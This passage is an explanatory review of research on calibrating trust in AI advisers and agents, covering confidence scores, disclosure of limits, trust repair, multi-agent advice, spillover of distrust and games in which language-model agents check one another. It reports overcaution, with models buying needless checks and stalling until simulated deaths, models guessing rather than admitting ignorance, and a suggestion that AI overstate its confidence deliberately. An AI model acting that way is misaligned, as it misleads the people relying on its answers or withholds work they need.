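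In this experiment, "good calibration" also means more than calibration in the usual statistical sense, where an AI is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it states 70 percent confidence. An AI that is right on half the puzzles and states 50 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to accept. Useful scores must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The matching labels in the experiment separated right from wrong perfectly, which no real system does, so the gain of 20 points is closer to an upper limit than to what to expect in practice.

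### Telling people that the scores are wrong

One remedy for an AI that overstates its confidence is to tell people that it does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its confidence. They were right about 65 percent of the time without help. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

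All participants practised on ten photographs before the 30 that counted. In the first experiment they received no feedback. In the second they read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, learned after each photograph whether their answer was right, and saw at the end how accurate the AI had been. The misuse rate in the table covers wrong advice that people adopted, and the disuse rate covers correct advice that they rejected.

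| Average stated confidence | Told about it? | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% (right) | No | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% (right) | Yes | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
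| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Without the information, only 26 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and most thought its confidence was appropriate. With the information, 74 percent recognised it. They adopted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy improved no more than it did without the information.

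Participants who knew that the AI overstated its confidence also trusted its predictions less. Their average trust rating was 4.4, compared with 5.2 for the uninformed group, although the AI was exactly as accurate for both. People who know that an AI overstates its confidence by ten points should only need to subtract ten points, so this lower trust is a kind of spillover from one quality of an adviser to another that had not failed.

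The wording may have increased the distrust. To explain overconfidence, the researchers gave the example of an AI that claims 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. Anyone who took the example literally would have put the AI's accuracy at 60 percent, below their own. But this can't explain why people with the underconfident AI also trusted it less, since the same reasoning should have made them value it more. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, so that overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence like a lack of skill. The feedback itself doesn't seem to have caused the distrust, since it had no clear effect on people whose AI was well calibrated.

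A more radical idea is to distort the scores on purpose. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in 2022 that an AI that appears more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's accuracy, according to Fregosi and colleagues. This makes sense if people give advice too little weight, but the exaggeration might have to be very large. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. If the evidence should multiply the odds by 6, the AI would have to present it as multiplying them by nearly 1,000 to have the right effect on such a radiologist, since 6^(1/0.26) ≈ 980. A colleague who took that figure at face value would be badly misled.

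People can also use a separate signal to decide when to trust an AI. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration* (Henrique, 2026), the signal comes from a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries different options and learns which ones work in which circumstances. On three datasets, it improved the results of decisions by 10 to 38 percent. In experiments with 500 people, participants performed significantly better when they could see the signal. The law school test-takers in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis needed this kind of help. But the signal is also advice from a machine, so people have to decide whether to trust it too. Like the beta reputation rule, it also depends on finding out how past decisions turned out.

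### Disclosing limits and adding warnings

Developers often describe a system's weaknesses once, before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), tested this kind of disclosure with 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how similar the image was to the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result. Participants rated how far they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, but made no diagnosis.

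The introduction differed between five groups. One group saw no example predictions, one saw examples in which the AI was confident, one saw examples in which it was unsure, and one saw an example of each. The last group also saw both kinds of example, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

Disclosing the AI's limits had no clear effect on trust in the system as a whole after the researchers controlled for existing differences between people, such as a general readiness to trust. It did affect ratings of individual predictions, though not consistently. When the researchers compared those ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, people who had learned about the limits differed clearly from those who had seen no examples on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. It made no difference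 whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst.

People's trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to improve because only the researchers knew which predictions were right. Participants could notice that the scores and the map disagreed, but they couldn't learn from the AI's mistakes. A dermatologist who receives biopsy results has much more information for judging the AI.

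Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, against about 3 percent for the introduction. Much of this difference could come from how calibration was measured, which was as the gap between a person's rating and the AI's performance on that person's set. If everyone had rated every prediction at 70, the gap would be 10 points for people whose AI was 80 percent accurate and 20 points for people whose AI was 50 percent accurate. The set would then explain all the variation even if nobody had noticed how accurate the AI was. The set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

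Warnings attached to each answer have a similar weakness. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people difficult reasoning questions and asked them to estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice, which the researchers had modified in one of three ways meant to prevent misplaced reliance. The modifications reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly rejecting its advice.

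Explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier research in which a persuasive explanation made wrong advice look reliable, an effect some researchers call the white-box paradox. In other experiments, an incoherent or irrelevant explanation made people disregard correct advice. An explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong, but language models can write fluent justifications for both.

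### Repairing trust after a mistake

An adviser that has made a mistake can apologise, deny responsibility, explain what happened or promise to do better. *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared these four responses in an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises eventually worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

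Restoring trust is desirable only if the adviser deserves it. Under the beta reputation rule described earlier, an adviser with nine successes and one failure scores 0.83, and an apology leaves that score unchanged because it adds no successes. But if users learn that engineers have removed the cause and the failure can't happen again, they have reason to disregard it, and the score returns to 0.91. A correct denial has the same effect, for example when a hospital's alarm failed because somebody had typed in another patient's blood pressure. Whether a repair improves calibration depends on whether the message is true, but experiments on repair mostly measure whether people like it.

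An apology may raise people's questionnaire ratings of trust in an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reviews research on how people respond when an AI errs or conflicts with other information. It finds that drops in reported trust don't consistently lead to comparable drops in reliance, and that few studies measured reliance after an adviser's performance had worsened.

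Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that repairing trust is too narrow a goal for teams of people and robots in emergencies. They focus on whether the team has enough trust for its current task, since the amount needed changes. A rescuer may trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building, but not enough to let it choose between continuing the search and helping a civilian to leave. The team can raise trust or reduce the amount it needs, for instance by having a person take over the controls. It should deliberately lower trust when the robot is becoming a poor match for the task. This is a proposed framework, and an experiment would have to show that a team can measure trust fast enough during a mission to manage it this way.

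### Which AI?

All these measures concern one adviser at a time. Much of the public discussion and many of the surveys are about trust in AI in general, but no single level of trust could fit all the systems people now use. The AA-Omniscience test, run by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of those questions. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

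Suppose two AI assistants each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first answers 59 percent wrongly (about 24 questions) and the second 4 percent (about two), and both decline to answer the rest. The first assistant's answers are then right 72 percent of the time, and the second's 97 percent. Someone who uses both equally and doesn't distinguish between them will find that about 83 percent of the answers are right. If she applies that figure to each assistant, she will trust the first too much and the second too little, even though her trust in AI as a whole is perfectly calibrated.

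Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, and the firm's test covers only factual questions. But whether a model answers or responds "I don't know" is a signal about the individual answer, much like the confidence labels in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment. The user can accept nearly everything the second assistant asserts and look up the rest, but she has to check far more of the first assistant's answers because she can't distinguish most of the questions it can't answer from the ones it can.

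## Experiments with people and several AI agents

Someone who consults two AI assistants has to decide how much to trust each and what to do when they disagree. Pilots face this problem when an air traffic controller's instructions are the opposite of a cockpit warning system's. If one assistant fails, the user must also decide whether to doubt the other.

### A trivia tournament with AI teammates

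Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. The agents ran on now-dated language models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and answered 30 to 80 percent of the questions correctly. Each team picked two agents as teammates. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp, and had to learn how good each one was by watching it play.

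In a *tossup* question, a moderator reads out clues that get easier, and any player, human or AI, can interrupt with an answer. A right answer earns 10 points, while a wrong interruption loses 5 and bars the whole team from answering that question. The players couldn't check an agent's answer before it counted, but between questions they could *mute* the agent, which stopped it from answering tossups for the rest of the game. One team asked to do this after an agent answered a clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat with "Willy Wonka", at 90 percent confidence, when the right answer was Christ.

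Teams in the tournament made 387 decisions about whether to let an agent act alone. Eight of the nine teams benefited from distrust, scoring more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. These eight achieved 79 percent of the gain possible if they had known in advance how every agent would answer. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points that its agents would have won.

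Muting agents helped teams even though most of the agents' answers were right. The agents got 29.4 percent of their tossup answers wrong, and the people 20.0 percent. If every wrong answer lost 5 points, an agent's answer earned 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5 = 5.6 points on average, and a person's earned 7.0. An agent with that record is worth keeping if nobody else on the team would have answered, but not if it keeps interrupting before a better human teammate can answer. Some agents were also much worse than average, and teams muted more on subjects where the agents did poorly, such as music.

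Teams muted agents too late in 73 percent of cases, at the best moment in 9 percent and too early in 18 percent. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average, about half of a 20-question game. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was more common but under-reliance was more severe. This fits how muting works, since a team that mutes a good agent gets no further evidence that muting it was a mistake. However, they also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which can't be right if the other figures are. The early mutings would make the overall average only about 1.8 questions too early (0.18 × 9.8), and the late ones would reduce that figure.

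Much of the lateness was also unavoidable, because a team has to see an agent make mistakes before it has a reason to mute it. The gains from muting are estimates, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly if an agent that spoke had been muted, or if a muted agent had spoken.

### Two-stage answers

A team that won a tossup then got a three-part *bonus* question. For each part, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two agents, and gave a final answer. Muted agents still took part in the bonus, so a team could distrust an agent's sense of when to interrupt and still use its knowledge. Lee and See would call this functional specificity.

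Across 1,440 of these decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given the right answer 59.4 percent of the time, and always picking the better one, with hindsight, 77.6 percent.

The table shows how often teams kept a wrong answer when a right one was available, and how often they gave up a right one. The error counts are calculated from the published rates.

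| Situation | Cases | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under-reliance: first answer wrong** | 998 | 39 | 3.9% |
| One agent gave the same wrong answer | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| Neither agent did | 967 | 19 | 2.0% |
| **Over-reliance: first answer right** | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| At least one agent gave the same right answer | 604 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Neither agent did | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

The cases add up to more than 1,440, so the exact counts call for some caution.

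The quiz teams' under-reliance rate of 3.9 percent is low compared with that of the dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, who rejected 36 percent of the correct advice that contradicted them. One reason is that the teams were unsure of their first answer in 820 of the 998 cases, and kept it in only 9 of those. When they were confident, they kept a wrong answer in 30 of 178 cases, or 17 percent. The definition of under-reliance also excludes teams that gave up a wrong answer but then chose the other agent's wrong answer.

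The over-reliance figure also makes teams look better than they were. The counts imply that in at least 359 of the 666 cases, both agents had given the team's own right answer, so there was no wrong advice to follow. When neither agent supported a team's right answer, the team abandoned it about one time in eight.

Half of all the under-reliance came from 31 cases in which one agent repeated the team's mistake while the right answer was also available. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the teams may have been reasoning well. The counts also imply at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one agent agreed and the other was wrong. So when one agent agreed with the team and either the team's answer or the alternative was right, the team's answer was right at least 85 percent of the time, and keeping it was the better choice. Teams still gave up 11 of the 31 wrong answers,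 but hardly any of the right ones.

Players also learned which agent to believe when the agents disagreed, and teams' share of correct picks in these cases rose from 27 to 75 percent over the rounds. Confidence scores helped little because each agent used the scale differently. Teams that chose an answer by its stated confidence were right only about half the time.

The question writers deliberately targeted weaknesses of AI and of people, which probably made muting and teamwork more valuable than they would be on ordinary questions. With today's stronger models, teams would also lose more by muting an agent.

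### When several advisers agree

The quiz teams treated agreement between agents as a sign that an answer was right. How strong a sign it is depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right with probability

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

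If the three advisers split two to one, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser. If all three always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run on the same model, they will always agree but still be right only 70 percent of the time.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people AI advice on whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. In the main study, each participant had one, three or five advisers. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right on exactly 70 percent of the test cases, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. Participants answered, read the advice and answered again.

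People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one, but using five did not improve accuracy further. The advisers had all learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared many mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right 78 percent of the time with three advisers and 84 percent with five. Participants also had to read every explanation, and wide disagreement confused them. When the advisers were nearly unanimous, people relied on them too much, but a single dissenter eased the pressure to conform.

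Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In one version, all three opposed the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In the last, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them throughout, and least when only one did.

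Agreement among the agents sometimes made people suspicious. Some participants saw the agents' repetition as a coordinated attempt to pressure them, and held on to their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and listened to the dissenter. When agents changed sides without explaining why, some people became more confident in the emerging consensus, while others suspected it was staged.

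The experiment tracked opinions rather than correct answers, so it can't show whether the trusting or the suspicious participants did better. Either reaction could be sensible, because participants had no way to tell whether the agents had reached their views independently. Lee and Lee propose showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources, which would help users decide how much weight to give the agents' agreement.

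In both experiments, people received advice from a group of AIs but did not supervise agents that could act on their own. The tournament came closer to supervision because a tossup answer counted before anyone could review it.

### One faulty aid among sound ones

When one of several aids fails, people can lower their trust in that aid alone, which researchers call *component-specific trust*, or form a single opinion of the whole set, which is *system-wide trust*. System-wide trust produces spillover of distrust when the faulty aid lowers their opinion of the others.

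Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one estimate of reliability. With only two aids, the less reliable one made up half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments in which unreliable aids made up a smaller share. The effect persisted with four gauges, and with eight gauges of which only one had an unreliable aid. False alarms spread more distrust than missed faults did.

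One unreliable agent can make people distrust the others, which can slow them down. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate, participants checked the drones' classifications more often and for longer, and made more mistakes. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although these were always right. Some of the extra checking was presumably of the inaccurate drone, where it was useful, but any time spent checking the other three was wasted, as it was for the duty manager who doubted all five of her agents.

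Spillover is not always a mistake, because one failure can be evidence of a fault that affects every agent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that two drones share a faulty sensor design, in which case each is right 60 percent of the time. Otherwise each is right 95 percent of the time. Before either has done anything, a person should expect the second drone to be right 91.5 percent of the time. If the first drone then makes a mistake, the chance of a shared fault rises to

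(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.47

and she should expect the second drone to be right only about 79 percent of the time. But if the second drone then gets ten verdicts right in a row, the chance of a shared fault falls below 1 percent, and her trust in it should return to almost 95 percent. Distrust of a sound aid is reasonable at first and becomes harder to justify as the aid builds up its own record.

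Some of the evidence for system-wide trust is ambiguous. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told about half of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. This group trusted the plane's other automated devices less than those who imagined an uneventful flight. A second experiment, with 120 people, had a similar result for a rental car with a broken fuel warning light. People who felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust, while age, gender and experience made no clear difference. Rice and colleagues treat the devices as unrelated, but a passenger might reasonably take one failure as a sign that the airline had maintained other devices poorly too. Participants also rated only imaginary machines and had no decisions to make.

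Other experiments found that people can keep their trust in one system separate from their trust in another. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant over several days. When one of the plant's three subsystems sometimes failed, participants lost trust in that subsystem but not in the others.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) tested whether giving each part of a system its own voice would help people trust each part separately. In the study, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through voice assistants. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant in each room. Everything worked perfectly at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40 percent of the time. The table gives average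 trust before and after the failures began, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Other three rooms (always worked) | 46 → 65 | 45 → 42 |

With four voices, the students lost trust only in the faulty part. With one voice, their trust in the working parts rose. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a failure in one room coincided with changed opinions about the others, but it is the opposite of distrust spreading. The working parts may have looked better next to a bad one, or the students may have learned that they worked, since trust of 46 was far too low for lights that had never failed. The number of voices had no clear effect on how often people used the assistants.

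These students worked without time pressure or a second task, unlike participants in many of the experiments that found system-wide trust. Lopez and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload may make people less able to judge each part of a system separately, and that more experience with the system might make this easier. If so, spillover would be worst in busy control rooms with new equipment, where unnecessary checking also does the most harm.

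People's distrust of one AI system may also spread to others with no obvious connection to it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) review two studies of this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In Richardson, Sachin and Schecter's *One Bad Apple* (2024), people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people who saw one AI behave immorally thought worse of AIs in general, and they generalised more from one AI to others than from one person to other people. Both studies tested people, so they don't show whether AI agents that work with one another also generalise distrust.

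Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment with 240 people and a single simulated AI, which checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images, with a different accuracy in each task. People who believed at the end of one task that the AI was 10 points more accurate than others did began the next believing it was 3 to 4 points more accurate. They then revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayesian updating would require, so a bad impression from one task faded slowly in the next.

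### Trust at second hand

A team member can lose trust in an agent without seeing it fail, because a colleague complains about it. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that an agent's reputation matters most to people with no experience of it themselves. In *TIP*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) modelled this effect mathematically for teams of several people and several robots, in the *trust inference and propagation model*.

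The model extends the beta reputation rule. Each person keeps a running total of good experiences, *α*, and bad ones, *β*, for each robot, and expected trust is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*). After working with the robot directly, the person updates both totals:

*α* rises by *s* × the robot's share of correct choices

*β* rises by *f* × the robot's share of wrong choices

The weights *s* and *f* differ between people, so the model can describe someone who takes failures harder than successes. When a teammate reports how much they trust the robot, only one of the totals changes:

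if the report is higher than the person's own trust, *α* rises by *ŝ* × trust in the teammate × the difference

if the report is lower, *β* rises by *f̂* × trust in the teammate × the difference

Suppose an operator has *α* = 6 and *β* = 4 for a drone, so her trust in it is 0.60. A colleague whom she trusts at 0.8 has worked with the drone and reports a trust of 0.30. If *f̂* is 5, *β* rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2, and her trust in the drone falls to 6 ÷ 11.2 = 0.54. If she trusted the colleague at only 0.2, her trust in the drone would fall to 0.58. Distrust of a colleague can therefore reduce the effect of that colleague's bad report on trust in the drone, whether or not the report is accurate.

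Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 15 pairs of people, who searched simulated sites for threats with the help of two drones. One drone was 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent. In each of 15 sessions, the drones were randomly assigned to the two partners. Participants searched ten locations per session and had three seconds to decide on each. At the end of the session, they saw how many choices they and their drone had got right. They then rated the drone they had used and told their partner the rating. Finally, they rated the partner's drone and the partner.

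The model's typical error in matching these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that ignored the partner's reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. This fits the idea that trust spreads by word of mouth, but the test was easy to pass. The full model had two extra weights to adjust for each person and drone, and the researchers fitted and scored both versions on the same ratings. Participants also had little to go on besides their partner's report when they rated a drone they had not just used.

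The rule has two weaknesses as a guide to how people should update their trust. If two operators have each worked with a drone and both trust it at 0.60, hearing this from each other should make them surer of that figure, but the rule changes nothing. The rule can also count the same experience twice. If an operator has a bad session and tells her partner, he trusts the drone less, and his next report lowers her trust again. The radiologists who counted one shadow twice made a similar error.

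The rule also assumes that teammates report their trust honestly. In the experiment they had good reason to, because their bonus depended on how well the pair did. They could not choose which drone to use, so the results show how distrust spreads through a team's ratings, but not whether anyone would have refused to use a drone because their partner reported distrusting it.

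## Experiments with teams made only of AI agents

Researchers can make an AI agent forget how its teammates have behaved, which they can't do with a person. Comparing an agent that remembers its teammates with a copy that doesn't shows how much the teammates' past behavior affects what the agent does. Researchers can also put agents in games where trusting the wrong teammate, or hesitating for too long, causes a simulated death.

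### An escape room where checking costs a coin

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put four agents in a survival game. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if somebody submits a password made up of all four answers. The agents can't see one another's answers. A public record shows only which agents endorse an answer to each puzzle, and a volunteer builds the password from these hidden answers. In each round, every agent does one of three things:

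- *Pass.*
- *Verify* a teammate's puzzle. The agent pays one of its four coins to see the puzzle and solves it. If its answer matches, its name joins the endorsers. If not, the record shows a rival answer.
- *Volunteer* a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the others score zero. Like the duty manager's five-part plan, the password works only if every part is right, and doing nothing causes harm.

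Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth was a script, which Chen could make right or wrong in any game. The other agents never learned directly that the script had been wrong and had to infer it from a conflicting answer on the record or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check a lot whoever their teammates are, so the number of checks alone wouldn't measure trust. Chen therefore ran each model in two versions, one that carried a summary of earlier games into the next and one that started every game with no memory. If the version with memory checks less after playing with a reliable partner, Chen counts the difference as trust. An unchecked answer can kill the agent that uses it, so an agent that saves its coin by not checking is relying on its teammates. The puzzles are equally easy for both versions, so better arithmetic can't explain the difference.

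Asking agents how much they trust each other would be simpler than observing their behaviour, but probably misleading. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) built trust between pairs of models, for instance through friendly conversation. They then had one model answer a trust questionnaire, play investment games and respond to arguments meant to change its mind. Its questionnaire answers had either little correlation with its behaviour or a strong negative one.

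The table shows Chen's results. The checks are totals per game for the three agents on the same model.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with a reliable partner | Change | Checks after the partner failed in the first game | Score with a reliable partner (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3.79 |
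| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 0.86 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4-mini cut it less, and Chen's paper calls this drop statistically significant in one place and not in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

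The four models may have learned to trust the team's whole routine more than the scripted partner in particular. The published shares suggest that fewer than a third of the checks each model skipped would have been on that partner, and the rest would have been on copies of the model itself. One Opus agent explained that the earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

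### Suspicion after a failure

After the partner failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks that went to the partner from 7 to 48 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 3 to 28 percent. Opus checked more than it did with a reliable partner but spread the checks over the whole team, including agents that had not failed. This is a spillover of distrust between AI agents. Chen describes Sonnet the same way, but after one early failure Sonnet made no more checks than it did with a partner that never failed.

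Whether agents suspect only the failing partner or the whole team may depend on how much evidence they have. When the partner failed in both of the first two games, Opus and Sonnet aimed more than half of their checks at it.

Agents also withdrew existing trust. In one schedule, the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus made 2.51 checks per game over the games in which the partner was right, compared with 1.33 when the partner never failed, and Sonnet made 2.87 compared with 2.20. The good start seems to have reduced the effect of the failures on Opus. In the last three games, it aimed 39 percent of its checks at the partner, compared with 55 percent when the two failures came at the beginning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead stayed more distrustful of a partner that failed after a good start than of one that failed at the beginning.

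Suspicion faded more slowly when failures came close together. Sonnet directed 57 percent of its checks at the partner after failures in the first and second games, but only 24 percent after failures in the first and fifth. The figures for Opus were 53 and 37 percent. Simply counting successes and failures would not produce such a gap, since the beta reputation rule gives the partner almost the same average trust over the games in question, 0.58 and 0.61. Chen suggests that an agent's running summary links two adjacent failures into an account of an unreliable partner. The spacing of the failures changed whom these two models checked, but barely changed their total number of checks.

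### Whether suspicion caused the deaths

In the games where Chen made the partner fail at some point, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 5.6 times per game, and 99 percent of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 checked 1.9 times per game and volunteered about twice as often.

Indecision was the main cause of death for every model, accounting for 68 percent of deaths even for GPT-5.1. Out of every 100 Flash agents that entered a game, about 56 died, nearly all from indecision and fewer than one from a wrong password. Out of every 100 GPT-5.1 agents, about 11 died from indecision and 5 from a wrong password. Flash's caution protected it from wrong answers, but compared with GPT-5.1, it had only about four fewer wrong-password deaths per 100 agents and about 45 more deaths from indecision.

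This result supports the outcome claim, that distrust makes decisions worse or later, but less strongly than it seems to, because the rules of the game build in much of the connection. An agent that checks can't volunteer in the same round, so if every agent checks or passes, one of them dies. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right when each delay is so dangerous, but in a game with no penalty for waiting, Flash would have lost only its coins.

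The connection between trust and high scores is also partly a matter of definition, because Chen measures trust by how much a model reduces its checking, and every check costs a coin. With a reliable partner, the less a model checked, the higher it scored, but models that formed more trust did not always score higher. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking by less than Opus and Sonnet did and still outscored both, because it had never checked much. In the games with failures, Flash scored 0.9 and GPT-5.1 scored 2.9. Even if Flash had survived as often as GPT-5.1, it would have scored only about 1.8, because it paid for so many checks.

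The models differ in more than trust. Flash may have been reluctant to volunteer for reasons unrelated to its teammates, and a model that never volunteers has more rounds in which to check. Comparing the same model under different conditions avoids this problem. Scores fell when the partner failed, but the failures also put wrong answers into the password, which could itself lower scores. A better test would vary how much one model trusts a partner while keeping the partner's performance the same.

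The samples are small too, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each schedule of failures. Flash scored higher with a partner that failed once (1.17) than with one that never failed (0.86), which is probably chance. Chen stresses that the results apply only to these six models and to the payoffs of this game. GPT-5.1 came first and Flash last in every condition, but the order of the other four changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 with a reliable partner. It fell to fifth place in every schedule that began with a failure, but came second when the partner failed only after three good games.

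### When a check is worth its price

Chen's measure shows how much an agent trusts, but not how much it should trust. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice exactly. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row about one or two imperfect partners, such as whether to delegate a task, pay for a test or help a partner improve. The best choice has the lowest expected cost over all remaining decisions.

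A test is worth buying only if its result could change the agent's next action and the expected saving exceeds the price. Many models bought tests that did not meet these conditions. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was to skip testing, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models together bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have had no value even if free. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it.

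The same models sometimes missed cheaper ways to learn about a partner. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more at the time but revealed how good a partner was. In one, an agent planning a route could follow one adviser at an expected cost of 1.860 or reserve both advisers' routes for 1.837. Reserving both would reveal only that at least one route had worked, while following one adviser would show whether that adviser was good, which reduced the total expected cost of the three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 chose the option that was cheaper at the time in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Yet in seven comparable scenarios that offered the information as an explicit audit, it bought the audit every time. Chu and Huang conclude that how often a model checks does not reliably show whether its trust is well calibrated.

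In one scenario, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also adjusted their caution in the right direction after a partner's success or failure, but they were always too cautious. The best policy was to keep a basic contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Both models chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

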